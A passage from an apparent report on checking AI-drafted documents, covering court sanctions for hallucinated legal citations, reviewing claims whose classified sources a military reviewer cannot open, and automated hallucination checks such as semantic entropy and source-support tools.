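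### Reviewers who relied on another check

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer who practised alone, filed a brief in a New York trademark dispute. Of the 60 cases it cited, 14 did not exist. Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) that Feldman testified to putting the brief through three rounds of AI review, using two legal products and then AI once more. He had not checked the citations himself. He said he "didn't have the time" to visit a bar association's law library, where he could have used the main commercial case databases.

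The account of the three rounds is Feldman's own, and Failla did not believe his theory that the software had introduced the errors while checking. She accepted only that AI had invented the cases. If the rounds took place, they left 14 invented cases in the brief.

Feldman had no colleague to catch the errors, but a small check of his own would probably have exposed them. If he had looked up ten of the 60 cases at random, he would have had about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 14, which would have been reason enough to look up the rest. At five minutes a case, those ten would have taken 50 minutes. A lawyer for another defendant spotted the problem within two days and emailed him a list.

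Feldman then repeated the mistake twice. His written explanation to the judge attributed to *Mata* a quotation from an article about that case. His next brief cited another case that did not exist, although his own earlier letter had the correct citation. Failla entered judgment against the client because Feldman had failed to check his filings.

Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*, a law firm's summary of the Illinois case *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, describes a brief from a large firm, part of which a partner with eleven years' experience wrote with ChatGPT. She knew that other partners would review her work, and several did. The lead counsel told the court that he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. The firm's policy gave that job to whoever had used the AI. The drafter seems to have relied on the reviewers while the lead counsel relied on her, and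 nobody looked up the cases. Another partner's review would have helped only if it included looking up the citations.

The partner also knew that AI could hallucinate and had published on the danger of using it without verification, but she said she had not realized it could invent case law. Knowing the general risk did not lead her to check the particular claims in front of her.

Opposing lawyers first noticed one invented case. The lead counsel argued that this was only one out of 58, but the opposing lawyers checked further and found 14 citations that did not support the brief's claims, and more hallucinations in two earlier filings. The first count was low because nobody had yet checked the rest. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and an individual lawyer $10,000.

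### Errors that enter after the check, or before the draft

In a Louisiana case, Paul Wilkins used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a brief in an injury suit against the retailer Lowe's. A law clerk who reviewed the draft found invented quotations. Wilkins asked Claude to correct them and filed the second version without reading it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reprints the judge's account, in which he wrote that Wilkins had "blindly and solely trusted Claude" to repair the brief.

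Edwards (2026), the judge in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, found the errors while deciding the motion. Two citations did not match the argument they were meant to support, which made him question the others. He found seven false quotations in all. Two were nearly right: one had "policy" instead of "purpose", and the other had "tortfeasor" instead of "defendant". A reviewer who compared only the general sense would have missed both errors. Lowe's lawyers had filed a response to the motion, but Edwards does not say that they noticed any of the errors.

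The clerk's work was wasted because Wilkins later replaced the version it applied to. A staff could easily make the same mistake if a section chief corrects the draft order at hour 18 and someone has a model regenerate it at hour 20. A check covers only the text that the reviewer read, and a model asked to fix one sentence may alter others. Wilkins, whom Edwards fined $1,000, promised that in future a person with a law degree would check every citation and quotation immediately before filing, which puts the check after the last change.

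People can also confuse versions when no model is involved, or claim to have done so. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes lawyers who said that a law clerk had filed an earlier draft by mistake. The court dismissed this as a "blame game" and held that lawyers must review their subordinates' work before filing it.

In an immigration appeal in Chicago, a lawyer may have copied fabrications into her brief from existing text. The brief cited two cases that did not exist and quoted one imaginary passage. The lawyer had been a chief federal immigration judge, according to Law360's *Danuta Dec v. Markwayne Mullin, et al*. Brennan (2026) recounts in *Dec v. Mullin* that the lawyer denied using AI and said she had presumably pasted the passage from an older brief, which she could no longer find. Her firm's caseload had grown sharply at the time. The judges found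 her denial plausible and admonished her but did not fine her.

The government's lawyers answered this brief without reporting the errors, and the judges raised them at the hearing. Brennan wrote that the government lawyers' failure also gave the court pause, though less so. The errors were in a passage on how closely an appeal court should re-examine the decision below. Both sides agreed on that point, so the government's lawyers had nothing to gain by looking up the cases.

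Routine paragraphs in an order are likely to get equally little attention, and errors in them can do more harm. For example, a staff might copy the casualty evacuation paragraph from last month's order. Nobody has a reason to argue about it, but people could die if the collection point is wrong.

In a California case, invented citations made it into a signed court order. *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (Hoffee and Berman, 2026) describes how one lawyer cited hallucinated cases in a letter to the other side. The judge then asked the opposing lawyer to draft the court's order, and the draft relied on the same cases. Neither the lawyers nor the judge had looked up the cases before the judge approved the order. A later reader would have had good reason to trust the citations, much as officers trusted the report on the Chinese ship because of its format.

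### Haste as a cause and as an excuse

Lawyers often blame lack of time. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a lawyer apologized for "phantom" quotations in a motion he had drafted with Claude because of "tight time constraints". The National Law Review describes a South Carolina lawyer with forty years' experience who rushed to draft a motion over a weekend and did not check whether the cases existed. The Straits Times also reports that time pressure appears as a factor in Charlotin's data.

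This fits the experiments on deadlines, but it is weaker evidence because a lawyer who faces a penalty has good reason to blame a lack of time, and nobody has counted the hurried lawyers who checked their citations anyway. More time also helps only if someone uses it to open the sources. Schwartz and LoDuca had obtained an extra month before they filed the first invented cases in *Mata*.

Experienced lawyers evidently do not always check either. The National Law Review also mentions a federal prosecutor with thirty years of experience who resigned in March 2026 after filing a brief with fabricated quotations. But experienced lawyers file many briefs, so a few such cases cannot show whether they check more or less often than beginners.

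### Why the cases give no detection rate

The number of cases in the database is the product of three quantities, and nobody knows any of them:

recorded cases = drafts containing fabrications × share that reviewers miss × share of those that a court notices and writes about

If courts noticed every fabrication that American lawyers filed, and 6,000 drafts had contained fabrications, the 587 recorded cases would mean that reviewers had corrected about 90 percent of those drafts. With only 1,200 such drafts, the share would be about half. Courts surely miss some fabrications, so the true share would be lower in both examples, by an unknown amount.

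Successful checks rarely leave a trace. The Louisiana clerk's work is public only because Wilkins undid it. Castel mentions another successful check in a footnote to *Mata*. The lawyers defending Schwartz had listed three of the invented cases among their authorities, then noticed the mistake and corrected it unprompted. Such corrections may be common, but only a study that recorded drafts before review could count them.

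### Whether penalties have reduced the failures

After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. By Vaquill's count, the database has 4 American entries involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. The monthly average rose from about 17 in 2025 to about 39 in 2026.

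Penalties have not stopped the failures, but they may still have made each lawyer more careful. If lawyers filed three times as many AI-assisted documents this year as last, for example, the share that led to a recorded case would have fallen by a quarter. Courts and volunteers may also have become better at finding and reporting cases. Without a count of AI-assisted filings, we can't tell from the data whether penalties have made lawyers more careful.

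Repeated cases in the same court are weak evidence of whether lawyers learn from others' penalties. Judge Sharion Aycock fined a Mississippi lawyer over $20,000 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). Six months later she removed four more lawyers, from both sides of one case, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. But decisions come months after filings, so some of the four may have filed before they could have heard of the fine. Feldman's case is clearer, since he repeated the mistake after a direct warning. Another court had also sanctioned the Illinois drafter for at least 12 invalid citations. People who learned from a first penalty would not reappear in the database, so these two may be unusual.

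The fines are probably too small and uncertain to deter much. Only 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers include an amount of money, and the median is $3,000. If we assume, for illustration, that a lawyer has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the expected cost is $300. Looking up 60 citations at five minutes each takes five hours, or $2,875 of a lawyer's time at the $575 hourly rate that Failla accepted in *Flycatcher*. Damage to the lawyer's reputation and harm to the client are stronger reasons to check.

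The sanction amounts don't measure how bad the review was either, because judges also punish what lawyers do afterwards. The Illinois court considered the lawyers' most serious misconduct to be what they did after they had time to find and disclose the full extent of the errors. A headquarters that wants people to report mistakes might likewise treat an officer who quickly admits a missed error more leniently than one who hides it.

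### What carries over to a command post

Courts have several safeguards that a staff may lack, including an opponent with a reason to look for faults. The National Law Review (2026) reports that on 9 October Failla awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had exposed Feldman's citations, partly because courts depend on lawyers to report such errors. Opponents can catch errors even in urgent proceedings. The National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) mentions an emergency bankruptcy motion in which opposing lawyers noticed the invented cases and alerted the party that had cited them. A brigade's nearest equivalent is its battalion staffs, who read its order closely, but in order to carry it out rather than to find faults.

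A judge also reads the filing before acting on it, and usually has days or weeks to do it. Feldman's errors were found in two days, which is fast for a court. In the 69-hour example, the battalions had 46 hours for all their planning, so if a mistake took two days to find, they would already have built their own orders on it.

However, reviews can fail in the same ways outside the courtroom. A section chief can read an annex for style, assume that the drafter looked things up, or approve a version that someone then regenerates. Edwards's response to the first mismatch would also suit a staff, since one invented control measure is a good reason to check all the others. A random spot check would trigger that response less often, though, because errors should be rarer in an order than in Feldman's brief. If 10 of 200 claims are false, ten random lookups have only about a 41 percent chance of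 finding at least one.

Legal citations are also unusually easy to check. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists and compare a quotation with its text, whereas a march time may depend on the state of a road that nobody has seen since the rain. But Charlotin points out that no lawyer knows every past case, so a lawyer can't recognize an invented one from memory, unlike the plans officer at Fort Polk, who could do so with a phase line.

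Published court decisions are open to anyone, so a co-defendant's lawyer could check Feldman's brief without his help. But a battalion that receives an intelligence estimate may have no right to see the reports it is based on.

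## Checking claims whose sources the reviewer may not see

Secrecy rules can prevent a reviewer from opening a source to check a claim against it, even when the citation is correct and there is plenty of time. The reviewer then has to rely on someone else's word or on other evidence, or pass the claim on unchecked.

### Four barriers to opening a source

The basic American rules for classifying information are in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), the text of a presidential order. The order defines three levels by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). An officer with a Secret clearance cannot open a Top Secret report.

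To read a classified source, a person must have both a high enough clearance and a need to know, which means needing the information for their own work. A replacement from another section could hold the same clearance as the author of a draft but have no need to know.

Senior officials can restrict access further by putting especially vulnerable information into a compartment, a separate program with its own list of readers. The order requires them to keep that list small. A reviewer with a Top Secret clearance who is not on the list can't open the report either.

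Originator control lets the agency that produced a report decide who else may have it. *Application of Dissemination Controls*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets policy for American intelligence agencies, bars anyone from passing such a report beyond its authorized readers without the originator's permission. Recipients may share it without asking within their own organization and with their headquarters and subordinate components. Sharing may therefore be easier between two military staffs than between an intelligence agency and a brigade.

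Sometimes a reviewer can see that a report exists but cannot read it. Under ODNI's *ICD 501*, a steward decides whether people who discover relevant information may receive it. ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) provides a way to contest the decision.

Some of these barriers are probably unnecessary. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported on a memo that blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and for trapping "vital data in stovepipes". An Air Force notice also described frequent over-classification. According to ExecutiveGov, the memo, dated 5 October, gave the Air Force 180 days to deploy AI classification tools on a small scale. If the tools reduce over-classification, reviewers will be able to open more sources. However, a researcher warned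 in Lawrence's article that the tools could also misclassify information faster than people do.

### One sentence and its two sources

The following example is invented and contains no classified information. An analyst at a division headquarters asks a model for a paragraph about an enemy bridging company. The model searches two collections and writes that the company reached the river on 3 May and cannot bridge it before 5 May. It cites a patrol report for the arrival and an agency report for the earliest bridging date.

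The agency report gives 5 May as the latest date by which the company will be ready. The model has presented it as the earliest date, but the enemy could cross on 4 May.

The brigade's intelligence officer, who has a Secret clearance, reviews the paragraph before it goes into the estimate. She opens the patrol report and confirms the arrival. The agency report is Top Secret, compartmented and under originator control. The agency lets brigades use the readiness date but not read the report, so she cannot open the citation. The date is plausible and nothing in the paragraph contradicts it. If she approves the paragraph, the brigade may leave the riverbank lightly defended on 4 May.

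She should not have received the sentence without the agency's agreement. The presidential order requires people who summarize classified information to carry its markings into the new document. ODNI also restricts any product that contains originator-controlled information to readers authorized to see that information. A citation that won't open may therefore mean that the draft has leaked restricted information, which is a matter for a security officer as well as a fact-checker.

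### What Directive 206 requires

Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets the rules for citations in intelligence analysis. Analysts must add a numbered endnote, called a source reference citation, whenever they cite a source directly or a specific judgement depends on one. The endnote gives the source's producer, date and classification, and an identifier precise enough to find the source. It should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form.

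Each citation also needs a source descriptor, in the text or in the endnote, which briefly explains what makes that source more or less credible. The descriptor may cover the source's access to the information, possible bias, the age of the information or the risk of deliberate deception. A source summary statement assesses all the sources together, explaining which ones matter most to the main judgements and where they support or contradict each other. ODNI strongly encourages summary statements but does not require them.

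In the example, the descriptor might be "an enemy officer with direct access whose earlier reports proved accurate." This helps the brigade officer judge how far to trust the source's report, but not whether the draft matches it. The error arose between the report and the draft, so an accurate descriptor would only make the false date more convincing. The descriptor would be more useful if the source were weak, for instance if the enemy officer had left the unit three weeks earlier.

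The reviewer can't check the descriptor either. Analysts must take descriptors from the source documents and explain any substantial change, but if the model drafted this one, checking it requires the same access as checking the date.

Analysts may also omit details from the endnote that would make it more highly classified than the main text, as long as someone with the right access could still find the source.

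The directive is less useful to a headquarters under time pressure. It covers only designated types of intelligence analysis, so an operations order that repeats the claim would not normally need the endnote. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, analysts may also send out a product without full sourcing and reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days, so the full citation for the bridging company could arrive after the enemy had crossed the river.

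### Searching with the author's permissions

Many drafting tools use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents and give the model the relevant passages. In permission-limited retrieval, the software gives the model passages only from documents the user is allowed to open. The presidential order requires computer systems that hold classified information to keep out unauthorized people, so a system whose users have different permissions needs some kind of access control. There is no known public description of how fielded military systems apply such limits to a model's searches.

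With this method, the author can open every document the model retrieved, but a later reader may have fewer permissions. In the example, the division analyst can open both reports, but the brigade officer can open only one. The system could instead search only documents that every expected reader is allowed to open, but that would exclude the agency report, so the brigade would get no readiness date.

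Suppose each of three reviewers can open 90 percent of a draft's sources. If each lacks a different tenth, only 70 percent of the sources are open to all three. But checking a source takes only one person, and 90 to 100 percent of the sources are open to at least one reviewer. A headquarters may therefore do better to send each citation to a reviewer who has access than to limit the model to documents that everyone can open.

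Permission limits can also hide contrary evidence. If a restricted report contradicts the draft and the author is not allowed to read it, the software leaves the report out. All the citations then open and support the text, but the conclusion may still be wrong.

Even with limits on retrieval, a model trained on restricted reports could reproduce their contents without citing them. Under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), if a system could reasonably reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output takes the highest classification and strictest controls of all those data, unless classification guidance justifies different markings. A reviewer with a lower clearance might then be unable to read the draft.

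The same directive requires developers to keep outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable, and to let intelligence staff follow Directive 206 where it applies. It also holds staff responsible for analysis they produce with AI and requires that they be able to challenge or reject the system's output. The brigade officer can reject the sentence about the bridging company, but she lacks the evidence to decide whether to do so.

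### Substitutes for opening the source

The brigade officer has five main alternatives. The time limits below come from ODNI's rules, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Substitute | Time | Would it expose the wrong date? |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague with access checks and attests | Minutes, if one is on shift | Yes, if the colleague compares the wording |
| The originator writes a release version | Up to 7 days, or 24 hours if urgent | Yes, if it includes the date |
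| The officer asks the originator for access | 3 to 7 days, or 24 hours if time-critical | Yes, if the originator agrees |
| She looks for independent reporting | Minutes to hours | Only if another report covers readiness |
| She marks the claim unverified | Seconds | No |

An originator who took the full 24 hours to answer would miss an entire planning cycle like those at Fort Polk. Originators may often reply sooner, but there are no public figures on how long they take.

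The officer can ask a colleague with access to the report for an attestation, sending them the exact sentence and citation. The colleague finds the passage, compares it with the sentence, and records the result, their name and the version they checked. An attestation that the report "supports the date" is much more useful than one that the colleague "reviewed" the paragraph, because the second could mean only that the report exists and concerns the right company. The division analyst might answer fastest, but has already accepted the model's reading and so may be less likely than a fresh reader to notice the mistake.

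This method costs two people's time and can fail, so it is worthwhile for fewer claims than a direct source check. If a check exposes a false claim with probability d, the earlier condition, that the chance of error times the harm must exceed the cost of checking, becomes

p × d × L > c

Suppose the two people spend ten minutes in total and the colleague catches 90 percent of false claims. If a false claim would cause two hours of replanning, the check is worthwhile when p, the probability that the claim is false, is above about 9 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the three-minute lookup. If it would cause ten hours of replanning, the threshold falls to about 2 percent. A staff should therefore reserve colleagues' time for claims like the crossing date, where an error would cause many hours of replanning.

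Intelligence agencies call the release version of a report a tearline. According to ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a tearline gives the substance of the report without identifying sensitive sources or methods, and its facts and judgements must be consistent with the original. The requester may propose wording, which the originator has to approve. The brigade officer could therefore submit the model's sentence as her proposed wording, and an originator who read it carefully would correct the date.

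In the release version, the originator may omit compartmented information, restricted material from foreign governments and details that identify the source. If these omissions remove the date, the reviewer cannot confirm or refute the claim from that version. The originator must notify recipients when its view of the source's credibility changes, but a brigade that has copied the claim into an order may have to notify its battalions itself.

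The officer can ask the originator for the report or just ask whether it supports the sentence. The originator may also know something that isn't in the report, such as that the source has since withdrawn the statement. A refusal to share the report must come with a written justification, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. If someone's life is in imminent danger and the answer can't wait eight hours, officials may use the emergency procedure in the presidential order, which allows disclosure to people who are not normally eligible.

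Recipients who may read originator-controlled information still need the originator's prior agreement before taking operational action on it, under ODNI rules. If the brigade wants to move its reserve because of the date, and its existing agreement with the agency does not cover the move, it can ask for permission to read and to act in one message.

*Independent reporting.* Agreement between independent reports can be strong evidence that a claim is true. Suppose 5 percent of claims of a given kind are false, and another report would agree with 60 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. If the other report agrees with a claim, the chance that the claim is false drops to about 0.4 percent. But if the other report's author copied the claim from the model's draft, the chance is still 5 percent.

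It can be hard to tell whether two agencies' reports are independent when the endnotes leave out details of their sources, because both agencies may have spoken to the same informant. A good summary statement should explain which sources meaningfully corroborate each other. A source also has to corroborate the specific claim being checked. The patrol report confirms that the bridging company arrived but not when, and a hurried reader might take it as support for the date in the same sentence.

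Marking the claim unverified is the fastest option, and it can prevent harm even though it leaves the error in place. The officer might write that a patrol confirmed the arrival but that she could not open the report behind the readiness date. The commander could then keep the riverbank defended from 3 May, which would be safe on either reading of the report. If half the draft carries such notes, however, readers will probably treat them like a general warning and stop noticing them. A battalion might also copy the date and leave out the note. A claim's origin can also be lost when someone blends sources, as reportedly happened with secret signals intelligence and public information in the Chinese ship case.

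### Where public evidence ends

The published directives describe what agencies should do, and they may change. ODNI's archived official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes Directives 206 and 505 but notes that the policies are under review.

There appear to be no public figures on how often reviewers meet citations they can't open, or on how accurate their colleagues' attestations are. Agencies may have measured both on classified networks, or nobody may have measured them, and the lack of public figures is not evidence for either. These questions matter more as models reach those networks. ExecutiveGov reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to deploy AI there.

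## Automated checks as aids to the reviewer

Software can do some of the checks a reviewer has no time for. A program can compare 200 claims with the division's order while a person is still looking up the first few, and it works as well at hour 20 as at hour 2. But a person still has to act on the results, so a tool's value depends on both what it catches and what the reviewer does with its output.

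Many automated tools are consistency checks, which look for disagreement among a model's answers or between a draft and its sources. The main types have different requirements and miss different errors.

| Check | Needs | Returns | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The original request and the model | A disagreement score | False claims the model repeats every time |
| Second model as critic | The draft and another model | A verdict on each claim | Errors both models make, and facts neither has seen |
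| Existence lookup | Names or citations, and an index | Found or not found | Real documents that don't support the claim |
| Source support | The draft and its sources | Supported, contradicted or unverifiable | Errors in the sources, and omissions |

### Asking the same question again

A model that has learned a fact will usually state it each time someone asks, while a model that is guessing will often guess differently. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this idea into a check that needs no outside documents. One version works as follows:

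1. Send the original request to the model again N times, with more randomness in its choice of words.
2. Ask a model whether each new text supports each sentence of the draft.
3. Count every "no" as 1, every "yes" as 0 and anything else as 0.5, then average the results for each sentence.

With 20 new texts, the number used in the experiments, a sentence that only two of them support scores 0.9 and deserves a look.

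The method did better than ones that use the model's own probabilities, but the test material was very inaccurate. GPT-3 had written encyclopedia-style passages about people, and 73 percent of the sentences contained something false. A program that flagged every sentence would have been right 73 percent of the time, but it would be right only 2 percent of the time on an order where 2 percent of claims are false.

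Semantic entropy applies the same idea to the meaning of short answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) notes that the probabilities of text fragments also depend on phrasing. The semantic entropy method therefore samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that the other follows from it. "The battalion crosses Amber at 0500" entails "the battalion crosses Amber", but not the reverse, so these answers go into separate groups. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure in which the software compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

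*HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, gives the formula in its simplest form. If K answers fall into M groups and group k contains n_k of them, then

p_k = n_k / K

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_M ln p_M)

Suppose a staff asks a model ten times which phase line a battalion crosses first. If all ten answers are the same, H is 0. If six are Amber, three are Copper and one is Slate, H is about 0.90. Ten different answers would give the maximum, about 2.30. The staff then picks a value of H above which the software flags the claim.

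This check may work well on invented control measures, because a model that makes up a name will probably make up a different one next time. But it would not catch an error in the model's input. If the transcription tool at Fort Polk had gotten the name of a phase line wrong, every new draft would have contained the same wrong name.

### False claims that a model repeats

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, claimed to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, also studied errors that a model makes consistently. They asked four models trivia and science questions, sampled 15 further answers to each question, and separated the errors a model repeated every time from those that varied.

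Each detection method's score is its AUROC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The ranges below cover all four models and both sets of questions.

| Method | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
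| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Program trained on the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy was among the best methods for detecting errors that varied each time the model answered, but it was useless for detecting errors the model repeated. The formula gives an entropy of about zero to any answer the model repeats every time, whether the answer is right or wrong.

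Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. If a staff moves to a larger model, its sampling tool could therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. The study tested models from 2024 on short questions, so the exact figures may not apply to current models or to operations orders.

In longer texts, automated checks may also miss fabrications that follow an earlier one. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first fabrication in a run with those immediately after it. In four small models, semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower on the later fabrications, which were nearly four times as common. For example, after a model invents a bridge, it can describe the traffic over it with low entropy. This is a single-author preprint, but if the result holds, a reviewer who confirms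 a flagged error should also check the unflagged sentences that follow.

### A second model as critic

A staff can also have another model judge each claim in the draft and send the reviewer the claims it rejects. GenAI.mil offers models from three companies, so this would be easy to arrange.

The argument for using a second model as a critic is that different models tend to make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. As a critic, Llama may not catch the other 90 percent, because it answered those questions without seeing Qwen's answers, whereas a critic reads a fluent draft and may go along with it. The figure also doesn't measure how many correct claims a critic would reject.

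In the table, combining two models did improve detection of repeated errors, but that method uses the internal activity of both models and needs training on answers already marked right or wrong. A headquarters could use it only with models it runs itself or models whose provider gives access to that activity. *SAC3* (2023) describes an approach that needs only the models' written answers. It rewords the question and also puts it to a second model.

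An AI critic can't check a claim against information it doesn't have. No commercial model has information about the phase lines a division drew this morning, so without the division's order it can judge only whether a name sounds plausible. Feldman's brief still contained 14 invented cases after three rounds of AI review, if those reviews took place.

### Looking up names and sources

An existence lookup extracts each citation from the draft, searches an index for its title, author and date, and reports whether it found a match. This would have exposed most of the invented cases in the court filings. It also performs a check that people tend to skip. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), researchers assessing answers about scholarly papers rarely noticed invented citation details. One expert noticed by chance, because the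 model had got the expert's own name wrong. Five experts found such details after receiving a list of error types to look for.

An automated lookup can only confirm references to sources in its index. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), which measures invented references in scientific papers, notes that real sources such as foreign-language journals and media articles can look fabricated to software, so people often have to check the results by hand. The study therefore counted how far the number of unmatched references had risen above the level before language models, rather than trying to label individual references as fake. That works for estimating a total, but a reviewer needs to know whether a particular reference is real.

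This kind of check works better on an operations order because the index can be complete. A short program could compare every control measure in the brigade's draft with the list in the division's order, and it would make almost no mistakes if both used standard spelling. It would flag names the brigade had created itself, which the staff could then add to the list. The program would not catch an error where the draft put a genuine phase line in the wrong place.

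### HemingwAI and source support

A source support check splits a draft into claims, searches the source documents for relevant passages and has a model decide whether those passages support each claim. HemingwAI, a tool from the government contractor ASRC Federal, does this for defence users and can run on networks with no outside connection. *HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) describes how the tool reduces each claim to a triplet, typically a subject, a relation and an object, then marks it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A small model also rates the whole answer for relevance, completeness and subjectivity.

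In one demonstration, the drafting model expanded the acronym PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI highlighted the contradiction and linked to the paragraph of Army doctrine with the correct term, Priority Intelligence Requirements. The link may be more useful than the highlight because it lets the reviewer confirm the error in seconds. The first version of HemingwAI linked only to whole documents, several hundred pages long, and the developers added page links after experts complained.

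The tool also gives each answer a confidence score, which is the share of claims it could verify. An answer with 18 verified claims out of 22 scores 81.8 percent. This is not the probability that the answer is right, though a hurried officer might read it that way. A wrong start time for an attack also lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong abbreviation.

On HaluBench, a public collection of about 15,000 questions with right and wrong answers, HemingwAI was 11 to 21 percent more accurate than Llama 3.2 alone. The test design weakens this evidence. The developers used random batches of 100 items, and at 70 percent accuracy, chance alone can move one batch's result by about 9 percentage points in either direction. HemingwAI also had the reference passages in its database, while the description of the baseline mentions only the question and the answer, so some of the gain may come from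 the passages.

ASRC Federal's own military experts asked the tool questions about Army doctrine and judged the results. Adams and Banerjee report strong agreement between the experts and the tool. They conclude that it can reduce the burden on analysts, but they give no review times, detection rates or false alarm rates, and no comparison with experts working without it. The trial shows that knowledgeable people found the tool useful, but not that it helps reviewers catch more errors.

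Published doctrine is also an easy source to check against because it changes slowly and has an official text. An intelligence section's sources contradict each other and go out of date within hours. If they include a model's earlier summaries, as in the staff college exercise, the software will confirm any errors repeated from those summaries.

### What people do with the evidence

Software can show the reviewer evidence and leave the decision to them, or it can present an argument for a conclusion. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared the two. They recruited 162 American adults through Prolific to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. Each person checked 15 details, about 30 percent of which were false.

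One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the third saw a model's explanation of the answer. The detection and false alarm rates below are calculated from the study's averages rather than reported in it, and they assume that exactly 30 percent of the answers were false.

| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
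|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

Readers given the paragraphs took over a quarter less time than those given the full article and judged the answers about as accurately. This fits the earlier experiment in which search results helped readers recognize false answers. Readers who relied on the explanations were faster still but missed more than half of the false answers. Their overall accuracy barely reflects this because most answers were true and they rarely rejected a true one. The differences in detecting false answers were statistically significant, but those in overall accuracy were not.

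In signal detection terms, d′ is between about 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups, but the criterion c rises from 0.35 with the article to 1.16 with the explanation. These rough figures suggest that people given the explanation could tell true answers from false ones about as well as people given the article, but were much more reluctant to reject anything. The calculation is only approximate because it treats each group as a single reader.

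The experiment put the explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers instructed the model to justify each answer, while telling participants that a different AI would check it. The model sometimes explained why a false answer was wrong anyway, and people might have missed even more false answers if it hadn't. A model told to look for faults should do better, and Irons and colleagues suggest explanations that set out the case for and against a claim. Still, a staff officer who asks a model to explain its own draft will probably get the kind of explanation the experiment tested.

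Participants would not have noticed the problem themselves, since their average confidence was almost the same in every group. They did not trust the explanations more than the paragraphs or the article, but those who saw the explanations trusted the AI behind the answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who had the article.

The type of answer also mattered. When the answer was a place or a technology, accuracy was similar whatever people saw. For lists and summaries, accuracy was higher with the full article than with an explanation, and the paragraphs fell in between. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on. Keyword search should therefore suit checks of unit names and timings, while checking an assessment of the enemy's intentions may require the whole report. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake,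 and professional analysts might be less willing to accept an explanation.

Another way to present evidence is to show the disagreement between samples. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages from GPT-3.5 on which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. People who saw conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable and answered more questions about the content correctly. The benefit was greater with two passages than with three.

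The experiment suggests that a second draft could make a reviewer read more carefully, although it used a single topic and had readers answer questions about a passage, which is different from spotting a false claim. Reading two complete orders would double the work, so a staff would probably want software that shows only the places where the two differ.

Highlighting needs less reading. In the Accenture experiment, orange marks helped business researchers, but people had helped to make those marks. In *HILL*, Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) describe a working tool they built to highlight possible hallucinations in ChatGPT's answers. They surveyed 17 people about the interface, tried the software on 128 questions and interviewed five users. They conclude that the tool lets users treat answers with more caution, but they did not run a controlled comparison of how many errors people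 caught with and without it.

In an earlier round with nine people, one liked a coloured confidence label because it was "immediately understandable without having to read a lot of text". Others did not know how the tool had arrived at the score. Reviewers could easily treat a label like this as a reason to skip the text.

### Twenty-three flags in an order

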